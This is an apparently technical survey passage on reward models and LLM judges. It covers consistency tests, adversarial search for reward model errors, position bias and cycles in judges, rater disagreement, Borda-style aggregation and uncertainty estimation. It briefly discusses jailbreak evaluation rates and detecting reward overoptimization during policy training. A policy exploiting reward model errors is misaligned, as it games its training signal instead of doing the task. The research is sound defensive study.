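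The researchers scored each reward model in two ways. Response consistency is how often the model scores a prompt's own answer above the answer to the other prompt in the pair. Instruction consistency is how often it scores an answer higher under its own prompt than under the other one. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B scored 53.6% on the first measure and 49.4% on the second, where guessing gives 50%. On ordinary test comparisons, the same models were right 75.6% of the time. Humans scored 82.8% and 81.7% on the two measures, but these figures come from a majority vote of three of the researchers on only 100 examples.

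The second measure is an unfair test of a reward model trained on comparisons, because it compares scores across different prompts. Shen and colleagues expected the lower result because their models had learned to rank responses, not prompts. The first measure avoids this problem, so its 53.6% result is a real failure. A likely cause is that both responses in a training comparison usually address the same prompt, so a network can predict most choices from signs of quality in the response alone, without learning to check that the response answers the question.

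Shen and colleagues proposed two fixes that do not increase the amount of training. The first, ConvexDA, makes five variants of each training response by replacing words with synonyms. It places the variants on a two-dimensional map of meaning and trains on one from the outer edge in place of the original. The second, RewardFusion, applies when the model scores a new response. It averages that score with the scores of very similar training examples, giving more weight to closer matches. Together they raised response consistency to 57.3% and instruction consistency to 54.1%, still more than 25 points below the human figures. The small gain from ConvexDA is unsurprising, since training on synonyms teaches the model to ignore certain differences in wording, and this test requires it to detect a difference of one letter.

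To test whether a reward model's consistency affects the final chatbot, the researchers fine-tuned a reward model directly on contrast examples. They trained one chatbot with it and another with a standard reward model, then had people compare the chatbots' answers to 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Raters preferred the first chatbot's answer 42.2% of the time and the second's 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. They rated the first as more useful (57.8% against 50.9%) but about equally factual (50.0% against 49.1%). These results support training on contrast examples, but the experiment did not use ConvexDA or RewardFusion, so it does not show that either would improve a chatbot.

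### A reward model that searches for its own errors

Paraphrase penalties and contrast examples both require a person to decide in advance what kind of change to test. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used the reward model to guide a search for its errors. Their method, REFORM, starts from a language model trained on the same preferences, which should therefore write good answers. At each step this model proposes its most probable next tokens, and the search chooses among them mainly by which one leads to the lowest reward. The result is an answer that ought to be good but scores badly. To find the opposite error, a second language model trained on reversed preferences writes answers that ought to be bad, and the search steers them towards high rewards.

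Pathmanathan and Huang ran the search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work had found that such examples strongly influence what a reward model learns. They kept a new answer only if the reward model misranked it, scoring a supposedly good answer below the pair's original bad one or a supposedly bad answer above the original good one. They then added these answers to the data with the ranking corrected and trained a new reward model. One dataset grew from 42,537 comparisons to 46,790, whereas a rival data augmentation method needed 340,296.

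On average, the new reward models lost less accuracy when the researchers padded the test responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelt harmful words. They did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. Accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to three pairs and nine pairs, and may be due to chance.

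No person labelled the new answers. REFORM assumes that an answer is good because a model trained to write good answers produced it, although Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked how often this held. If that model and the reward model learned the same mistake from the data, the search can't expose it. Pathmanathan and Huang also say the method finds examples of failure without explaining them and can't generate every failure.

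### Cycles and order effects in judges

A model that gives each answer a numerical score cannot rank answers in a circle, since r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C) imply r(A) > r(C). A judge that compares answers two at a time may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because it makes each comparison separately. Majority votes among people can also form cycles, even when each voter's ranking is consistent. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes another contradiction, in which a judge scores one answer higher on a five-point scale but prefers the other when it compares them side by side.

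A scalar reward model trained on the judge's verdicts cannot represent a cycle in them. Suppose the judge makes each of the three choices in the cycle 88% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are then equal for A, B and C, so the reward model predicts 50% for every pair, as if the judge were indifferent.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often such contradictions arise when a judge compares three language models' answers to the same instruction. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the verdicts were intransitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 20.9% to 22.9% regardless of how close the models were. These contradictions affect leaderboards.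 When the researchers ranked 20 models by their win rates against a fixed opponent, only 20% kept the same rank regardless of the opponent.

Cycles arise partly because a judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first. But GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where changing the order changed none of its verdicts. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the order effect but produced more cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more cycles with step-by-step reasoning, even though the reasoning made the judge more accurate.

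Order effects are much more common than cycles when the answers are close. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles after forcing all the summaries to a similar length. When a judge had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of its verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Cycles appeared in at most 1.7% of the triples in which every verdict stayed the same after the swap, but only 117 to 365 of the 800 triples met that condition in each setting.

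With the article placed before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 reversed 53% of its verdicts when the order of the summaries was swapped. It was not guessing, because it chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for only 1%. A coin toss would also reverse about half the verdicts, but with 25% of pairs in each group. With the article after the summaries, the same judge leaned towards the second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

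Newer and larger judges tend to do better, but not always. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far one position's share of wins was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. Of three recent reasoning models that the researchers had expected to stay below 0.05, only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. This measure records only the net lean, so reversals in opposite directions cancel out. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries, choosing whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, with a milder lean of 68 to 38.

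When a judge scores answers individually instead of comparing them, the order of the answers can't affect the result, but the prompt still lists the possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that judges favour scores in certain positions on that list. Averaging over different orderings of the list evens out this bias, but it improved agreement with people only for judges that were strongly biased to begin with.

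### Inconsistent or uncertain

A reward model can contradict itself whether its predictions are uncertain or confident. Suppose it scores A above B by 0.1, and after a rewording scores B above A by 0.1. Its predicted chance that people prefer A goes from 52% to 48%, so the ranking reverses, but both predictions are close to even. If the gap instead goes from 3 to −3, the prediction goes from 95% to 5%. Both predictions are then confident, and at least one is wrong. Someone who saw only one wording would have no reason to doubt the score.

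Some of the evidence fits the first case. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was generally more consistent when the answers differed more in quality. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they cannot tell two summaries apart. If that were the whole explanation, a tie option should have removed most of the reversals, but in six of the eight settings it increased the share of pairs on which the two orders gave different verdicts. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 declared a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs, and its reversals rose from 53% to 70%. A tie option worked better when judges first wrote an analysis of each summary under separate criteria. Disagreement between the two orders then fell by 44% to 65%, compared with judging by the same criteria without the tie option or the written analysis. However, much of the agreement consisted of ties, and the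 judges named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of pairs.

The programming test gives clearer evidence of confident inconsistency. Misleading comments pushed eight of the ten models that Wu and colleagues tested below 50% accuracy, and one down to 10%, whereas a model that had only become unsure would drift towards 50%. Since most of the models failed in the same direction, comparing them would often have shown agreement on the wrong program. The failures REFORM found also came from altering responses in the training pairs with the lowest loss, where the reward model gave the correct choice its highest probabilities.

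More comparisons can settle a close call, but a steady bias needs a correction. *OSCAR* (2026) warns that statistical models of judges can fail to separate the two. Suppose being first adds 1 to the log-odds that a judge picks an answer. The judge's verdicts on two close answers, averaged over both orders, then respond to a difference in quality only about 79% as strongly as they would without the bias. An analyst who ignored position would underestimate how well the judge recognises quality. OSCAR estimates the effect of position separately and so recovers the judge's real sensitivity.

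A reward model's internal state may also contain signs of instability that do not appear in its score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the reward model's internal state as a long list of features, few of them active at once. A small classifier trained on these features recognised inputs altered to reverse a ranking much better than one trained on the raw internal state. The classifier was trained on deliberately altered examples, so it may miss kinds of alteration that were not among them.

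A simpler check is to score several rewordings of a response and see how much the scores vary. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the variation in a reward model's scores under small changes to a response as a stand-in for disagreement among people, and favours responses whose scores change little. This can catch a score that depends on a particular choice of words, but not an error that every rewording preserves. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers will overrate every paraphrase of about the same length, so the scores will barely vary.

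## Disagreement among the people who give the feedback

People who compare responses disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier answers. In the earlier example, 100 people split 60 to 40 between a terse summary and a fuller one, which could happen for several reasons. Some labels may be careless or unstable, and the same people would answer differently another day. The raters may have different tastes or values, in which case the same 40 would always choose the fuller summary. Or the split may come from hidden context, a circumstance that affects the choice but is missing from the reward model's input. For example, the people who chose the terse summary may have been reading on their phones.

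A Bradley-Terry model fits the same reward gap to a given split in preferences, whatever caused the split, but the remedy depends on the cause. If people give unstable answers, the remedy is better data collection. If the model's input omits circumstances that affect their preferences, the remedy is to add them. If their values differ, the developer has to decide whose preferences count.

### How often raters agree

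For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets whose public versions had contained only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

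On 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, raters favoured opposite responses and at least one rater's preference was more than slight. On 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, at least one rater considered the first response significantly better and another considered the second significantly better.

The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why raters disagreed, allowing several causes for each pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 disputes, formatting in 20% and 32%, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. One ambiguous prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24% of disputes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects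 individual taste rather than mistakes by raters. Their method can't fully separate the two, because an inattentive vote between a long and a short response looks the same as a preference about length.

A standard reward model's scores do not show which pairs of responses people disagreed about. When Zhang and colleagues used a small gap in Bradley-Terry scores to predict disagreement, the results were slightly worse than guessing (0.44 to 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5), even when the model was trained on every individual vote. A language model acting as judge named a winner about as often on disputed MultiPref pairs (73.8%) as on pairs where people agreed (73.1%).

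### Raters who contradict themselves

Some recorded preferences may be non-attitudes, the survey researchers' term for answers from people who have no opinion on the matter. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes in two datasets. In PRISM, which contains ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical prompt and response differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences the rater had constructed on the spot.

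In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts made the same request in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. These results come from only three pairs of prompts, which a single researcher judged to be equivalent.

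In the paper, removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency here is the variance of a person's ratings across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. The measure does not use repeated questions, so a careful rater who finds one question about privacy harmless and another dangerous can count as inconsistent.

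Ghafouri and colleagues counted the flips by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether its harm exceeded 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 labels compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and the combined count of 28 is 18.6% of about 150. If the simulation covered 150 prompts, removing the less consistent raters changed only about 11% of the labels.

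The more consistent half also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half makes the panel stricter and perhaps more reliable. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### How a fitted model can overrule a majority

Perfectly consistent raters can still produce a reward model that contradicts most of them. Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, the other 45% rank them B, C, A, and the dataset contains the same number of comparisons for each pair.

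| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Prediction of the fitted Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A beats both B and C by 55% to 45%. But B wins all of its comparisons with C, so it wins 72.5% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 55% and C wins 22.5%. The best-fitting scores are 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. The model therefore ranks B first and predicts that 63% of people prefer it to A, when only 45% do.

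The reason lies in the training loss. With equal numbers of each comparison, the loss is lowest when, for every response, the predicted win rates add up to the actual ones:

Σ P(A preferred to c) = Σ (actual share preferring A to c), summed over every other response c

In the table, A's predictions of 37% and 73% add up to 110%, the same total as its two actual results of 55% each. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the response with the most actual wins must get the highest score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in general that a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate, which is equivalent to the Borda count, a long-established voting rule. The proof assumes that every pair of responses is compared equally often and that the model is flexible enough to give each response any score.

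The order of A and B therefore depends on C. If the dataset compared only A and B, A would lead by log(55/45), or about 0.2. A developer can change the winner by choosing which responses to include, even if everyone's opinions stay the same.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters falsely ranked B last, A would come first, because its average win rate would stay at 55% while B's fell to 45% and C's rose to only 50%.

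Putting B first may be reasonable, since B is everyone's first or second choice and 45% of people rank A last. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. It also notes that the comparison with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous range of responses and changes as the data come in.

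Sometimes no response beats all the others. Suppose that 40% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle, so a majority prefers another response to whichever one a reward model ranks first. The Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, because its average win rate of 55% is slightly above A's 52.5%.

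### Hidden context and jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" broadly, to include who the rater is, what instructions they followed and any momentary lapse of judgement. Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grant out, which greatly harms the students who need it.

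Comparisons record how many people prefer a response but not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 20% of users are low-income students, who would rate an answer about the grant 10 out of 10 and the alternative 2, while the other users would rate them 5 and 6. The grant answer has the higher average rating, 6.0 against 5.2, but it loses the comparison 80% to 20%. The researchers prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. The Bradley-Terry ranking does match it under certain conditions, chiefly that hidden context causes the same pattern of variation for every response.

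Distributional preference learning, their proposed method, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version, which they call categorical, the model assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. The spread is meant to capture variation across raters and circumstances, so it need not shrink as the data grow. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons cannot determine the scale of such a model, because doubling every μ and σ leaves all the predictions unchanged. That does not affect which response ranks higher.

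Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. When a reward model is trained on both halves, its input doesn't include which instruction applied, so the instruction is hidden context.

The researchers then had each model score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful response scored higher.

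| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

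Learning a distribution by itself gave a higher jailbreak rate than the standard model. The improvement came from ranking responses by the low end of their distributions. In one of the paper's examples, a harmful answer about cutting down a stop sign had a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider spread, so its 1st percentile was lower.

The method also detected the conflict between the two instructions without being given information about it. With the normal version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpful half and 77% for the harmless half, but only 53% for the two combined. The experiment tested only which of two given responses a reward model scored higher. The researchers did not train a chatbot using the new scores.

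### Raters who differ in ability

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that all raters share one underlying reward but differ in how reliably they act on it:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x) · [r(A) − r(B)]))

Here x describes the rater, and s(x), which the researchers call rationality, depends on characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models. If A's reward is 2 points higher than B's, a rater with s = 1 picks A 88% of the time, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A rater with s = 0.5 picks A 73% of the time, one with s = 0 picks at random, and one with a negative s usually picks the worse response. Because the model multiplies s by r, the researchers alternate between adjusting s with r fixed and adjusting r with s fixed.

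The fitted reward has a confidence interval whose width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. In simulations with 200 comparisons, 95% confidence intervals contained the true reward 91.7% to 94.3% of the time. With 600 comparisons, they did so 94.9% to 95.3% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons they built from PRISM ratings. Two film reviews had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183, so the data do not show which is better. Two replies to a request for a Bloody Mary recipe had estimated rewards of 1.445 and −0.101, and the interval for their difference, 0.384 to 2.708, excludes zero.

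These intervals may be wider than necessary. The formula adds the variances of the two scores as if their errors were independent, on the grounds that different language models wrote the answers. But both scores use the same fitted weights, so for similar answers much of the error cancels in the difference between their scores.

The assumption of a single shared reward is a bigger problem. A rater with consistent but unusual tastes often picks the response with the lower fitted reward, and the model can only represent this as low rationality. Liu and colleagues estimate that raters aged 55 to 64 score 0.28 higher on rationality than the baseline group. These raters may judge more carefully, or the fitted reward may be closer to their tastes.

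### Noise or information

Researchers have interpreted the disagreement in HH-RLHF in opposite ways. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the dataset is noise, which a reward model should learn to ignore. But part of the conflict between labels is expected, because half of the raters had instructions to look for helpful responses and the other half for harmful ones, so a label that is correct under one instruction can look like an error under the other.

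*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) provides some evidence of faulty labels. A public reward model trained on HH-RLHF still contradicted the human choice on 26% of the dataset's pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked against the human choice both before and after this training, compared with 86% of the pairs that it had ranked as the human did both times. Since the two models were trained independently, Revel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to noisy or ambiguous labels. But two language models can share a bias, so their agreement does not prove the human wrong.

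If disagreement is mostly noise, it makes sense to give reliable raters more weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) jointly estimates the true labels and each rater's reliability, then uses these estimates in training. It reports better alignment on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 does not identify individual raters, so the method uses each rating's position in the list as a rough substitute for the rater's identity. With any such method, a rater who consistently holds a minority view may look unreliable.

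The opposing view is that discarding minority answers loses information. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963 from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. The researchers had 20 Malaysians mark each response as acceptable or not, instead of choosing a single winner. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, and on 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support.

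That percentage cannot show that the extra responses reflect coherent alternative views. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, and some of them refer to local or cultural considerations.

Asking the same person the same question again can help distinguish noise from a settled preference, because only noise should change from one occasion to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that repetition cannot resolve every disagreement. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, and both will answer consistently. Repetition may also show that a minority's preference is real, but it can't show how much weight that preference should have against the majority's.

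### Whether penalising disagreement makes answers bland

Some methods lower a response's score because people disagree about it. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) argues that even occasional bad answers drive users away, so a chatbot should avoid responses that some people find excellent and others poor.

Such a penalty can also lower the score of a response because some people find it unusually good. Suppose that everyone rates a plain answer 5 out of 10, while a more distinctive answer gets 5 from 80% of people and 10 from the rest. The distinctive answer has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Subtracting one standard deviation gives it a score of 4, below the plain answer's 5, even though nobody prefers the plain answer. Since people often disagree about length, format and style, a policy trained this way could learn to give cautious, conventional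 answers.

How likely this is depends on the form of the penalty. Ranking by a low percentile would make the two answers tie at 5, which ignores the enthusiasm but does not punish it. It could even protect a minority. In the Pell Grant example, the answer that leaves out the grant has the lowest rating of all, 2, so a method that knew those ratings and avoided the worst outcome would include the grant. Zou and colleagues mainly use another rule, which replaces the average rating with

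V = −(1/β) · log E[exp(−βR)]

where R is a randomly chosen person's rating and β sets the aversion to low ratings. Raising anyone's rating can only raise V, so this rule would choose the distinctive answer.

Zou and colleagues also separate two reasons for caution. The first is that when ratings vary widely, a few ratings give a poor estimate of the average. This justifies a penalty that shrinks as more people rate the response. The second is a dislike of disagreement itself, which leads to a penalty that remains however many people rate the response and that more data cannot justify.

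The evidence so far does not show a loss of quality. On the prompts that divided people most, Zou and colleagues' method selected responses that people rated higher on average than the baseline's, and the ratings varied less. In the jailbreak experiment, ranking by the 1st percentile lowered accuracy on helpfulness by at most two points. But people rate answers one at a time, so the average rating can stay the same while a policy's answers all become alike. Both experiments also only scored or selected finished responses, whereas a policy trained against the penalty would have far more opportunity to drift towards inoffensive answers.

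## How uncertainty about a reward is estimated

A standard reward model gives each response a single score, with no sign of how far to trust it. Most methods for estimating uncertainty produce several plausible scores for the same response and measure how much they vary. Suppose that five reward models, trained on the same comparisons, score two responses to one prompt:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
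|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.29 |

On average the models score B higher by 0.4, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a 60% chance that people prefer B. But they nearly agree about A and differ widely about B. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, expresses this as an interval for each response:

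r ± β · u

Here r is the mean score, u is the standard deviation and β sets the width of the interval. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) With β = 2, the interval runs from 1.7 to 2.3 for A and from −0.2 to 5.0 for B. A ranking counts as confident only if the two intervals do not overlap, so this one is not confident, because A's interval lies entirely inside B's. Calculated from the ends of the intervals, the chance that people prefer B ranges from 8% to 96%.

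This test is cautious, because it allows for B's reward being at its lowest while A's is at its highest. B's reward minus A's is −1.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.8 in the five models, so four of the five score B higher. The standard deviation of this gap is 1.14, less than the 1.45 from adding the two separate standard deviations. The range within two standard deviations of the mean gap, 0.4, still includes zero, so the ranking is also uncertain when judged by the gap.

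The same scores can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The five models put the chance that a person prefers B at 21%, 52%, 62%, 71% and 86%. If p is one model's prediction, the variance of the label splits into two parts:

variance of the label = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p)

The first part, 0.047, is epistemic, and the second, 0.196, is aleatoric. So about a fifth of the uncertainty about the next person's choice comes from not knowing which model is right, and more comparisons could remove only that fifth.

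The methods differ mainly in where they get the alternative scores:

| Method | Source of the spread | Cost of scoring a response | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | Separately trained reward models | One pass through every model | Epistemic |
| Several heads | Small output networks on one large network | One pass, plus the heads | Epistemic |
| LoRA ensemble | Small sets of added weights | One pass for each set | Epistemic |
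| Dropout | Random removal of parts of the network's state | One pass, plus repeats of the last layer | Epistemic |
| Bayesian linear head | A range of plausible weights in the last layer | One pass, plus a matrix calculation | Epistemic |
| Mean and variance | A spread that the network predicts | One pass | Mainly aleatoric |
| Quantiles with conformal intervals | A range of ratings that the network predicts | One pass | Mainly aleatoric |

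### Why scores must be centred first

The standard deviations for A and B are meaningful only if the five models share a zero point. Shifting the models' scores for this prompt by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 leaves every gap between A and B, and so every prediction, unchanged. But it raises A's standard deviation from 0.16 to 16.0 and B's from 1.29 to 17.1, so A no longer looks much more certain than B.

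*RewardUQ* describes centring as crucial but often overlooked. It centres rewards with Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison. Another option is to choose one reference response for each prompt, subtract its reward from that of every other response, and measure the spread of the differences across models. Each model's offset cancels in the subtraction. Neither method corrects differences of scale, so a model with larger gaps between rewards than the others still inflates the spread.

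### Ensembles and cheaper substitutes

A full ensemble consists of several complete reward models trained with different random seeds, sometimes each on its own random resample of the comparisons. It makes the fewest assumptions of any method here, but using five models with 7 billion parameters each means storing 35 billion parameters and running every response through all five models. The ensemble captures the variation that a new seed produces, including differences in how the networks represent text, which methods that need less memory and computation mostly hold fixed.

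Putting several heads on one shared network avoids most of the computation needed to train separate networks. Banerjee and Gopalan used linear heads, which end up nearly identical if they train to completion on the same data. *RewardUQ* tests 20 heads, each a small network with two layers of 128 units, and penalises each head for moving away from its random starting weights. The heads come to agree where the comparisons favour some scores over others strongly enough for the training loss to outweigh this penalty. Where the comparisons provide little information, the heads stay close to their starting weights and disagree. Their spread therefore reflects a lack of data, to the extent that the shared network represents the relevant features.

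Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) falls between the two. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but B and A together have only 131,072 if their rank (the inner dimension they share) is 16. *RewardUQ* trains eight rank-16 adapters. They share one stored copy of the large network, but each alters its internal layers and needs its own pass, so scoring takes about as much computation as with eight full models. The adapters can also become too similar. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, mention this criticism and a remedy from earlier work, an extra loss term that pushes the adapters apart.

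Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero. Developers normally use it during training, so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one value, and switch it off afterwards. Leaving it on gives a slightly different score each time. The version in *RewardUQ* trains a policy with DPO, places dropout just before its last layer and computes the implicit reward under 20 random selections. The layers before the dropout, which take most of the computation, run only once, though the implicit reward also needs the reference policy's probabilities. A drawback is that the spread of the scores depends on the dropout rate, which the developer picks, and at a fixed rate the spread need not shrink as comparisons accumulate.

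### A Bayesian linear head

The last layer of a typical reward model computes a weighted sum, r = θᵀz. The embedding z is the list of numbers that the network produces for a prompt and response, and θ is a list of weights. A Bayesian linear head replaces the single best θ with a normal distribution over plausible ones. The standard deviation of the score is then

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where

H = Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

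The sum runs over the training comparisons, with z⁺ for the chosen response and z⁻ for the rejected one. Each comparison adds evidence about θ only in the direction in which the two embeddings differ. The weight w equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice. It is 0.25 for an even prediction and about 0.10 for a prediction of 88%, because a nearly certain outcome provides less information. The term λI expresses a prior belief that θ is close to zero. The inverse of H represents the remaining uncertainty about θ, and multiplying it by z on both sides gives the variance of this response's score.

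In a simple example, the embedding has two entries, and λ and w are both 1. In each of 99 comparisons, the two responses differ by 1 in the first entry and not at all in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with z = (2, 0) has an uncertainty of √(4/100), or 0.2, while one with z = (0, 2) has an uncertainty of √(4/1), or 2. The second uncertainty is larger because the comparisons give information only about the first entry's weight, so the estimate of the second entry's weight depends entirely on the prior.

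The distribution is a Laplace approximation, which treats the training loss as quadratic around the best weights, with curvature H. Where the curvature is high, small changes in the weights would fit the comparisons much worse. *RewardUQ* leaves out w so that new comparisons can update H without recalculating all the old terms. Since w is never above 0.25, leaving it out makes the evidence look at least four times as strong as it is, and makes u at most about half as large as it should be wherever the data outweigh the prior.

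The formula can also include uncertainty about an offset that both responses share. If one entry of z encodes the topic of the prompt, it is the same for both responses in every comparison, so H contains only λ for that entry. The formula then gives high uncertainty for any single response on any topic, even though the topic shifts both scores equally and cannot change their order. Applying the formula to z_A − z_B, instead of to each response separately, removes this uncertainty.

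In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) use a similar formula but build the matrix from the embeddings of individual responses, not from their differences. A topic that appears often in training therefore counts as familiar, even though the comparisons don't show how much reward it deserves. As a result, u measures how closely a response resembles the training text more than what the comparisons determined. Assuming an infinitely wide network, they prove that the error in the reward is, with high probability, at most a multiple of u plus a constant. They then drop the constant, so u can rank responses by uncertainty but does not bound the error.

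The calculation takes little compute because the inverse matrix can be computed in advance. For a 4,096-entry embedding, it takes about 17 million multiplications per response, while a 7-billion-parameter network needs billions to process a single token.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues checked the estimate using a gold reward model with 13 billion parameters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a proxy of the same size and recorded its responses every ten steps. On both datasets, u rose as the gap between the proxy's scores and the gold scores widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, which takes up roughly as much memory, tracked the gap less well. On the Reddit summaries, its uncertainty did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models instead of three did not help. This is evidence that u can be used to detect overoptimization during a run. But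 u and the gap both grow as training goes on, so the result does not show that u can be used to identify which of two responses from the same stage is overrated.

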